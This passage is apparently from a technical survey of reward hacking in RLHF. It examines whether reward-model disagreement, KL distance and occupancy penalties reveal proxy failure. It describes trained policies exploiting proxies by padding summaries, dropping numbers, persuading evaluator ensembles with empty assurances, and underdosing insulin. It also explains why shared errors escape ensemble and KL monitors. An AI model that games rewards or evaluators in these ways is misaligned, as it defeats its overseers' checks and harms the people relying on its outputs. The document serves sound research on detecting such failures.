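Here $\kappa$ is the evidence, in nats, that one label on a hard input gives about which world is real. The $n$ labels together give at most $n\alpha\kappa$ nats on average. A standard inequality then implies that any guess about the world is wrong with probability at least $\tfrac14 e^{-n\alpha\kappa}$, and each wrong guess incurs a loss of $\gamma$.

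When 1% of inputs are hard and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $0.11\gamma$ after 1,000 labels and below $0.0001\gamma$ after 10,000. The bound therefore allows the gap to shrink to almost nothing as labels accumulate, despite the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

The result depends on an assumption about what the learner can observe. A real label names an action. Suppose action A is better in the first world, and labels name A 60% of the time. In the second world B is better, but labels name B only 40% of the time, so they again name A 60% of the time. The labels look the same in both worlds, so no number of them can reveal which world the learner is in. If there are two actions and the worlds' rewards mirror each other, the learner's worst-case shortfall stays at $\gamma/2$ or more, however many labels it collects.

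In the proof, Gaikwad treats the learner as able to see whether the label favoured the truly better action, but that would require already knowing which action is better. The bound remains true, since $\gamma/2$ is larger, but it greatly understates the problem. The calculation would fit a set-up in which labels favour the better action 60% of the time in both worlds. Those labels are noisy but right on average, so the theorem would no longer be about bias.

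Gaikwad also considers an oracle that flags the hard inputs. The developer labels only flagged inputs and follows the majority, which reduces the expected shortfall to $\eta$ with about $\tfrac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\log(\gamma/\eta)$ labels. With the same numbers as before, 230 labels reduce the shortfall to 1% of $\gamma$. The developer must draw about 23,000 inputs to find that many hard ones, or twice as many if the oracle catches only half of them.

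This guarantee has the same flaw. If the labels are biased, the oracle shows where to distrust them but not which action is better, and the majority is still wrong in one of the two worlds. Trusted judgements on the flagged inputs would show which action is better, and a few would be enough in Gaikwad's example because all the hard inputs are in the same world.

Gaikwad shows that when optimization reweights inputs by their proxy scores, the share of hard inputs grows if they score above average. Training likewise shifts a policy's outputs towards summaries that exploit a labeler bias if they score above average.

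One way Gaikwad suggests flagging hard inputs is to look for disagreement between two preference models trained on different views of the data. If both models learned the same labelers' bias, they will agree on the inputs it affects and the flag will stay off. Optimists can answer that the judgements should come from sources with different weaknesses. For the confident but inaccurate summaries, a second group of labelers could check every factual claim against the post, and their disagreements with the first group would show where the original labels were biased. That works for mistakes that more care would catch, but it fails if both groups find the same false claim convincing.

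## Does disagreement among reward models rise when the proxy fails?

Developers can train several reward models on the same comparisons and watch whether their scores diverge, which takes more computing but no extra labels. If five models give the same summary very different scores, at least some of those scores are wrong. Experiments have found that the scores spread apart as training moves a policy away from the labelled outputs. But some exploits raise all the scores together, and no calculation on the scores alone can detect those.

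### Building an ensemble and using its spread

A reward model consists of a large network that turns text into a list of numbers and a small final layer, the head, that turns those numbers into a score. The ensemble that needs the least compute duplicates only the head. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) put three heads on one shared network and used the lowest score as the reward. This worked about as well as three complete reward models and took less memory and training time.

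A fuller version fine-tunes several complete copies of one pretrained model, changing only the random seed, which sets the head's starting values and the order of the training data. The copies still share everything the model learned in pretraining. The version that takes the most compute also repeats the pretraining, so each member starts from a different network.

Developers can train the policy on the mean of the reward models' scores, on the minimum, or on the mean minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. Suppose five models score one summary 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.0, and all score another summary 1.2. The first summary has the higher mean, 1.4 to 1.2, because of one high score. The second has the higher minimum, 1.2 to 0.9, and also scores higher under the variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$, 1.2 to 1.08. Developers can also leave the spread out of the reward and use it only as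 a warning.

All of these uses except the plain mean require the models' scores to be on a common scale. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores for the same post, so two models could rank every summary identically and still appear to disagree. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) address this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

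### Disagreement during training

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold rewards and labeled pairs of outputs for 46,000 prompts. In one version of the experiment, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human labelers.

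In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, using the minimum across reward models or a variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but using the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization, but removing it also required a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

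They also measured the variance of the five scores during reinforcement learning. When the policy trained on the plain mean, the variance rose almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. This is the best direct evidence that disagreement can signal when the proxy is failing.

With noisy labels, the variance among reward models rose by only about 20% when it was subtracted from the reward. This penalty led to a higher final gold reward, but it also removed most of the warning signal. Runs with the variance penalty but no KL penalty still overoptimized somewhat, and an alarm set at a 50% rise in variance would probably not have gone off. The variance also started much higher with noisy labels, so developers can't reuse a threshold from one dataset on another.

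Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. The third task was to write news summaries consistent with the article. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each network five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

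That similarity disappeared on outputs selected for high scores. On the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their top scores to different outputs from the same set of 16 more than half the time. The researchers also sampled outputs every 2,000 steps while training a summarization policy, and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. The labels evidently did not determine how to score the outputs that the policy was moving towards.

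Varying the pretraining seed also made ensembles more useful. In best-of-n sampling for Reddit summaries, the selected outputs beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single large reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed. A larger reward model scored these outputs, but it was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles and may have shared some of their errors. A language-model judge not trained on those comparisons found more overoptimization in the reinforcement learning runs.

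### Exploits that the whole ensemble rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for ways in which the trained policies' outputs had moved far from both the starting policy and the labelled data. They found five, and training on the ensemble's mean score prevented none of them:

- The helpful assistant wrote about half of its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the labelled answers had that format, whether labelers had preferred or rejected them.
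- The Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from its post also doubled.
- The news summaries, which the researchers had trained for factual consistency, became much shorter.
- The news summaries also left out most numbers, which is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong.

The evidence that the members agreed comes mainly from policies trained against each member separately. For length and missing numbers, all these policies changed in the same direction. For lists, only three of the five members produced the jump to about 50%, so the members may have disagreed somewhat about that exploit, but a reward averaged over all five still encouraged it.

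Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, labelers preferred slightly longer Reddit summaries, so suppose five reward models learn to add 0.9, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 points per extra hundred characters. For a summary 500 characters longer than usual, the mean score rises by 5 points, while the standard deviation of the scores is only 0.35. The minimum score rises by 4.5 points, so even a cautious rule that uses the minimum would still push the policy towards padding.

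Differences in method explain much of the contrast with Coste and colleagues' more optimistic results. Their labels came from the gold model, apart from random flips. Human preferences for length or copying form a pattern that all the ensemble members can learn, but random flips don't. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained each policy roughly to convergence at each strength of KL penalty. They examined the outputs as well as the average reward, which can reveal an exploit that spreads while the average gold reward keeps rising.

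Both papers found that ensembles beat single reward models, but that in reinforcement learning an ensemble alone did not always stop overoptimization.

### Why shared errors leave no trace

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out which errors disagreement can detect. Suppose $J$ judges (reward models or language models used as scorers) each give an output its true quality plus an error. The errors average zero over the outputs being scored, have variance $\sigma^2$, and have an average correlation $\rho$ between judges. Let $\bar e$ be the error of the judges' mean score, and let the disagreement $D$ be the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Then

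$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2\,[\,1 + (J-1)\rho\,]}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{\sigma^2\,(J-1)(1-\rho)}{J}$$

The first formula adds up $J$ variances of $\sigma^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances averaging $\rho\sigma^2$, then divides by $J^2$. The second follows because the judges' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the spread around that mean. The two quantities therefore add up to $\sigma^2$, so for errors of a given size, less disagreement means a less accurate mean.

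Afrin and Shihab also define an effective number of judges, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, which is how many independent judges would give an equally accurate mean. For five judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
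| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

A developer who assumed independent errors would estimate the error variance of the mean as $D/(J-1)$. This gives the correct 0.20 in the first row. At a correlation of 0.8 it gives 0.04, but the true value is 21 times as large. Adding judges would hardly help, because the effective number of judges cannot exceed 1.25 at that correlation.

Common-mode error can also grow during training without affecting disagreement. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, each judge's error could consist of a shared part with variance 0.8 and an individual part with variance 0.2. If training then drives the policy towards outputs on which the shared part's variance is ten times larger, the error variance of the judges' mean score rises from 0.84 to 8.04. Expected disagreement stays at 0.16 because it depends only on the individual part.

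Selecting for high scores makes the shared error more harmful. Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the judges overrate the winner of best-of-K sampling by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant added to all scores for the prompt. With $K = 64$ and five judges, the bound is 1.3 for independent errors and 2.6 at a correlation of 0.8. At the higher correlation, the bound is twice as large even though the judges disagree only a fifth as much. The bound does not cover a policy that training keeps moving towards the judges' errors.

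No statistic calculated from the scores can recover the shared error. Suppose $h$ is any function of the prompt and output that averages zero. Adding $h$ to the true quality of every output and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, along with anything calculated from them, but it changes the error of the mean score by $-h$.

Suppose every judge scores list-format answers one point higher than equally informative prose. The judges are right if people value lists that much, but they all make the same one-point error if people don't care about lists. The scores are identical either way, so telling the cases apart takes an outside judgement of quality or an assumption about how the judges err.

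Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a compatible result for policies trained on an ensemble. They treat the members as independent draws from one training procedure and prove that, as the number of members $n$ grows, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the procedure's average reward model, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the procedure produces unbiased reward models, this limit equals the gold reward of a policy trained on the gold reward itself, but if the procedure is biased, a larger ensemble reproduces the bias more closely.

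Their guarantee is also weak at the settings developers use. It multiplies the difference between the ensemble and its limit by a constant that can be as large as $e^{2M/\lambda}/\lambda$, where $M$ is the largest possible absolute reward and $\lambda$ here is the weight of the KL penalty. With $M = 1$ and the Reddit summarizer's weight of 0.05, the constant can reach about $5 \times 10^{18}$. This is a worst case, and ensembles of five clearly help in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why so few are enough.

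### How correlated real judges are

Afrin and Shihab estimated these quantities for real reward models, using a held-out reward model as the standard of quality. A panel of four judges from three model families had an effective size of only about 1.5. The held-out model's mistakes are indistinguishable from an error shared by all four judges, so the true effective size may be higher. They also cite Kohli (2026), who found about two effective votes in a panel of nine leading language models from seven families.

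In another audit, they tested every combination of five judges on grade-school maths problems, using exact answers as the gold standard. With 32 candidate answers per problem, using all five judges instead of one raised the share of problems where the selected answer was correct by 2.8 percentage points and made the selected answers' scores less inflated. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores, including taking the minimum and penalising disagreement, reliably selected better answers than the plain mean. This is a limited test because the model writing the answers got only 3% right.

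Judges from different families can share an exploit even when their scores are combined cautiously. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on grade-school maths and rewarded it when an evaluator judged its answer correct. With a single evaluator, the reward eventually rose while accuracy fell, and the answers filled with empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

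The researchers then averaged the verdicts of four evaluators from different model families, including the model being trained. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators approved. In the single-evaluator version, giving the evaluator the known answer for 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse.

Requiring unanimity doesn't solve the problem either. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a panel of three judges from different model families accepted a larger share of wrong answers after training than before, even though all three had to approve. Zhou also proved that if every judge approves a wrong answer, any rule for combining their verdicts will accept it too, provided the rule never counts an extra approval against an answer. The proof doesn't cover a variance penalty,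 but that penalty is zero when the judges give the same score.

Judges can also wrongly reject the same good outputs. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with other language models as judges. Strict judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. On one question set, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

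A majority vote of five judges therefore passed the prejudice on to both trained models, which refused to name 85% and 95% of the former states' capitals they had known before training. Overall accuracy and the share of refused questions were both normal for judges that strict.

### Disagreement compared with other signals

If disagreement marks outputs where the proxy fails, training data selected for high disagreement should help more than random data. Afrin and Shihab tested this in a small pilot. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the prompts where the judges disagreed most and compared it with one trained on the same number of random prompts. A held-out judge scored the first model higher in all three repetitions, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, but the 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069.

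The pilot is too small to show a benefit or rule one out. The ensemble's mean also supplied the preference labels, so even a much larger pilot could not have corrected the judges' shared errors. Afrin and Shihab note that Gleave and Irving (2022) found that ensemble uncertainty is only weakly related to a reward model's error.

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, compares several signals at successive checkpoints of small, GPT-2-scale policies. One signal is the reward model's uncertainty, measured with Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute. The reward model scores each output four times with random parts of its head switched off, and the spread of the scores is used to estimate its uncertainty. Two outside language-model judges also rated the outputs. Abahana counted a prompt as reward hacking if the proxy reward rose between two checkpoints while the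 main outside judge's rating fell.

A simple statistical model used measurements from the earlier checkpoint to predict these cases. It ranked a random case of reward hacking above a random other case 82% of the time, but about five out of six of its alarms were false. The main judge's earlier rating was the strongest predictor, with a standardized coefficient of 0.96. KL divergence had a coefficient of −0.28. Uncertainty was the second weakest of the ten predictors, with a coefficient of −0.16, so higher uncertainty went with slightly less reward hacking when the other measurements were held fixed.

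This is weak evidence against ensembles. Four dropout samples from one head probably vary less than separately trained models do. The judge's earlier rating has a built-in advantage, because failure is defined partly by a fall in the rating and a high rating has further to fall. The same prompts could also appear in both the predictor's training and test data, so its accuracy on new prompts may be lower.

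Abahana also subtracted uncertainty from the reward. The rate of reward hacking fell from 14.5% to about 11%, but the interval for the reduction includes zero.

### Interpreting a rise or a flat reading

When disagreement among the reward models rises well above its level on the checked outputs, and differences in scale don't explain it, the existing labels probably don't determine how to score the policy's current outputs. That is a good reason to ask for human judgements, but it does not establish that the policy is exploiting the proxy, because the models' individual errors partly cancel in their mean score. In the table's first row, disagreement is highest and the mean is most accurate.

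Flat disagreement is harder to interpret. It means the judges' individual errors probably haven't grown much, provided the policy has not trained to keep disagreement low. It gives almost no evidence about whether the errors they share have grown, and the doubled summaries and missing numbers suggest that training finds shared errors quite easily.

Developers can make disagreement more informative by choosing reward models with different pretraining and keeping at least one of them out of the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues found that models with a different pretraining seed from the model that selected the outputs gave those outputs much lower scores than it did, and lower scores than models with the same seed did. A held-out model with different pretraining could therefore expose errors peculiar to one pretrained network. But if it was trained on the same human comparisons, it would probably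 also give longer summaries higher scores.

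## Does distance from the reference policy show when the proxy fails?

Standard RLHF already computes KL divergence from the reference policy for its penalty, so monitoring it takes almost no extra work. Experiments since 2022 suggest that there is no single KL value at which gold reward always begins to fall. Developers can still use a KL threshold to decide when to stop training or collect new labels, but only after using gold labels to find where gold reward peaks for that particular task, reward model and training method.

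### Two curves for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard because human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they wanted. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold reward.

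Two formulas fitted the results well. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy was

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward climbs at first and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it back down. Each method has its own pair of values. In reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ served for every size of proxy, and $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. (The second formula can't hold right at the start, where its slope is infinite.)

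The gold reward also followed the best-of-n formula's curve beyond the data used to choose the formula. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) before they ran the experiment out to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

The curves are averages over many prompts, and a single prompt can behave differently. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000, at a distance of 9.3 nats, was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, the highest of all.

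### Finding the peak

Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives the distance $d^*$ at which gold reward peaks:

$$d^*_{\text{best-of-}n} = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

The gain at the peak is $\alpha^2/4\beta$ for best-of-n and $\beta d^*$ for reinforcement learning. Because $\alpha/\beta$ sits in an exponent in the second case, a small error in it moves the peak a long way. Here are two made-up reinforcement learning runs, both with $\alpha = 1$:

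| | $\beta = 0.4$ | $\beta = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gain at 1 nat | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gain at 4 nats | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| KL at the peak | 20 nats | 106 nats |
| Gain at the peak | 1.79 | 3.09 |

The runs are identical at a KL of 1 nat and differ by about 10% at 4 nats, but one peaks at five times the KL of the other. A developer would need precise gold measurements early in training to tell them apart.

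The developer can't fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ without gold labels, because both describe the gold reward. The proxy reward is little help because it keeps rising after the gold reward peaks, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. Gao and colleagues could predict the peak for proxies of different sizes, but they used trends in gold scores on the same task.

### The same KL under different methods

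Reinforcement learning took far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the peak gold reward, and far more to fall from it. A KL threshold taken from a best-of-n experiment would therefore stop a reinforcement learning run much too early. KL grows roughly with the logarithm of n in best-of-n sampling, while in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL, although reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold reward.

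Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting either reward. A summarizer that switched from "but" to "however" everywhere might be an example. They also note that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while raising KL only a little.

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty separately and found that it acted like early stopping. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, but a stronger penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on it. At a given KL, penalised policies had higher proxy rewards but no higher gold rewards. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

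Policy size had surprisingly little effect on when the proxy failed. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. This gives some support for reusing a KL threshold on a larger model, but it rests on only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues expect the curves might not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

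### More labels move the peak

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold rewards, but found no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, so the best of $m$ draws is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

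Two things limit how good a response the policy can pick. A KL budget of $K$ lets it choose roughly the best of $e^K$ responses. And $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so the data cannot identify anything better than the best of those. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, then

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons and proxy can get within a constant factor of this limit. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would allow about 2.3 more nats. The formula can't set the initial budget for a real task, because nobody knows $p$.

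It also explains why gold reward stalls but not why it falls. The proof that the limit is attainable uses an ideal proxy, whose score is the expected gold reward given the comparisons. Optimizing harder against that proxy might not raise the expected gold reward, but it cannot lower it. The decline must therefore come from real reward models extrapolating worse than the ideal proxy.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold labels for proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation with clean labels, and about 95–96% when random noise changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80%. A curve in plain $\log M$ did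 about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ for that proxy, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

In these experiments, the researchers selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model without training a policy, and they used no human labels. They located each peak by looking at the gold scores, so a developer without gold scores still would not know where to stop.

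Retraining the reward model during the run moves the peak much further. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to $k$ rounds of reinforcement learning with fresh labels between them, assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same across rounds and that the distances $d$ add up. Under these assumptions, retraining adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold reward and multiplies both the peak gain and the value of $d$ at the peak by $k$, so the KL at the peak grows by a factor of $k^2$. Five rounds would move the peak in the first made-up run from 20 nats to about 500.

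Gao and colleagues did not test those assumptions, and they expect the formula to fail if the rounds are too short. Still, the formula suggests that developers who collect fresh labels can't rely much on KL from the original reference policy to detect when the proxy fails. Distance from the policies whose outputs labelers judged most recently would be a better measure.

### Large reward errors at almost no distance

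*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a low KL divergence from the reference policy limits how much can go wrong only if very large reward errors are rare enough.

Suppose the proxy reward is the true utility plus an independent error, and the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$. The reference policy then produces an output with an error above 1,000,000 once in a trillion tries. Now take a policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand tries and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average proxy reward is higher by at least 1,000. If $a$ is the new probability of these outputs and $q$ the old one, the KL divergence is approximately

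$$a \log\frac{a}{q} = 0.001 \times \log\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-12}} \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

The policy has gained no true utility, because outputs with large errors are no better on average than other outputs. At the Reddit summarizer's setting of $\beta = 0.05$, the KL penalty subtracts only 0.001 from a proxy reward gain of 1,000.

A policy can get the same gain in proxy reward at an even smaller KL divergence, about 0.00003 nats, by producing outputs with errors above a billion once in a million tries. The construction works for any heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than every exponential as $t$ grows.

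Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is light-tailed, the largest possible gain in its average shrinks to zero as the KL divergence from the reference policy does. For a normally distributed reward, a policy at $K$ nats can raise the average by at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, which is 0.2 standard deviations at 0.02 nats. They also prove that if utility and error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility of the best policy without limit.

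That seems to contradict the falling gold rewards that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that real errors depend on utility, and they give an example in which the proxy is right on average at every level of utility. Utility has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except where utility lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle range. However strictly a developer selects, average utility therefore levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but within the middle range, outputs with higher utility still pass the threshold more often.)

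They also tested whether the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, were heavy-tailed. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with light tails.

Next they searched for strings that the larger model scored unusually high. A policy that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the chatbot and would gain only 0.026 in average reward. Heavy-tailed errors therefore don't seem to be a problem for these models, although the search covered a tiny part of the space of possible strings.

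Training would also have to sample the extreme outputs. If the reference policy produces an output once in a trillion tries, a run that samples a few million outputs will almost certainly miss it, unless smaller errors lead the policy there step by step. Kwa and colleagues likewise present these policies as possible, but not inevitable, results of optimization. Clipping the reward to a fixed range rules them out, but it can create a new mismatch between the proxy and the true reward if the true reward is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are.

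### A distance that limits the damage

*Correlated Proxies* offers a different measure of distance that does come with a guarantee. Its definition of reward hacking requires that true reward fall below the starting policy's level and that the proxy correlate with true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. The second condition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies.

In a traffic simulation, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journey times as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. Self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps never completed their journeys.

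The guarantee concerns the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, giving later steps less weight. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, and measure changes in each reward in standard deviations under that policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

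The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ is 1 less than the mean squared density ratio from the earlier coverage bound, with the ratio now between the two policies' occupancy measures. The proof again applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this time to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, which has variance $1 - r^2$.

If $r = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 4$, the proxy has to rise by more than 1.2 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement in the true reward. A rise of 1.6 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.5. A developer can check this during training without new labels, but needs gold judgements of the starting policy's behaviour to estimate $r$.

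RLHF's usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions, but small differences in actions can add up to very different outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the starting policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* proves that for KL and every similar divergence between action distributions, there is some environment in which a policy improves its penalised proxy reward while doing worse than the starting policy on the true reward.

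The choice of chi-squared over KL also matters because KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it barely increases when a rare output becomes enormously more likely. Chi-squared averages the ratio itself. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy has a KL of 0.02 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

The researchers compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

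| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Penalizing occupancy made a clear difference for glucose control and the grid, where the policy acts over many steps. When a chatbot gives one response per prompt, its response doesn't affect what it sees next, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent and the last row compares only chi-squared with KL. Their difference, 0.13, is smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. Agents that hold long conversations or use tools are more like the glucose controller, so the usual penalty may protect them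 less than it does single-response chatbots.

The researchers chose the best strength for each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer normally cannot do. They also had no formula for occupancy divergence, so they estimated it with a network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The accuracy of the measured distance therefore depends on how well that network performs.

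### Penalising only suspicious outputs

If distance from the reference policy is often harmless, penalising every output for it prevents some improvement. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied the KL penalty to only about 10% of the samples while training an image generator. It picked samples that the proxy ranked much higher within a batch than two other reward models did, a one-sided form of ensemble disagreement. It also reset the reference policy to the current one whenever the KL passed a threshold or after a set number of steps, and gave extra weight to good images that differed from the rest.

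One proxy measured whether images contained the right objects in the right arrangement. Training without a penalty raised the proxy score from 0.63 to 0.95, but the images' score on a separate model of human preferences, not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73. With an ordinary KL penalty, the preference score was 10.17, but the proxy score reached only 0.81. The full method from He and colleagues scored 0.95 on the proxy and 9.27 on the preference model.

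The selective penalty allowed a much higher proxy score than the ordinary penalty, with some loss of image quality. The comparison doesn't isolate the selection step, because the method also resets the reference policy and rewards diversity. Without the diversity term, the preference rating was 8.61. The method also depends on the two extra reward models, so it would miss an exploit that those models reward as highly as the proxy does.

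### Coverage in a Wordle experiment

Density ratios can also serve directly as an alarm. Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, tried this on a half-billion-parameter model that plays a word-guessing game. The game allowed only 156 words, so Roussel could calculate the exact probability of every guess.

Roussel recorded 2,000 games by one policy, with 15% of the guesses random, and weighted each game by its density ratio, which is how many times as likely another policy was to play it. The alarm was based on coverage, the fraction of the recorded games that effectively still count after weighting. Coverage is roughly 1 divided by the mean squared density ratio, and Roussel decided in advance that anything below 0.05 was unreliable.

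The flawed proxy gave more credit for letters in the wrong position than for letters in the right one. The true score rewarded solving the game quickly.

| Policy | True score | Coverage | Guesses the recorded policy would almost never make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with slightly different settings | About the same | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed proxy, no exploit learned | About the same | 0.48 | 2% |
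| Trained on badly chosen games | Fell | 0.12 | 12% |
| Given more lessons in good play | Roughly doubled | 0.03 | 1% |
| Three reward-hacking policies | Fell | 0.00 | 15–16% |

Coverage collapsed for every reward-hacking policy, including one that solved more games than before but took longer to solve them. However, the alarm also went off for the best player and did not go off for a policy that had simply become worse.

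Roussel then compared one of the hackers with a harmless policy at a similar distance from the recorded policy. Four of six statistics based on the weights pointed to the hacker, but none met the criterion set in advance, that it track the gap between proxy and true score better than it tracked distance.

The last column of the table separates the groups better, but it might not if the exploit were made of ordinary guesses. Roussel did not build such an exploit.

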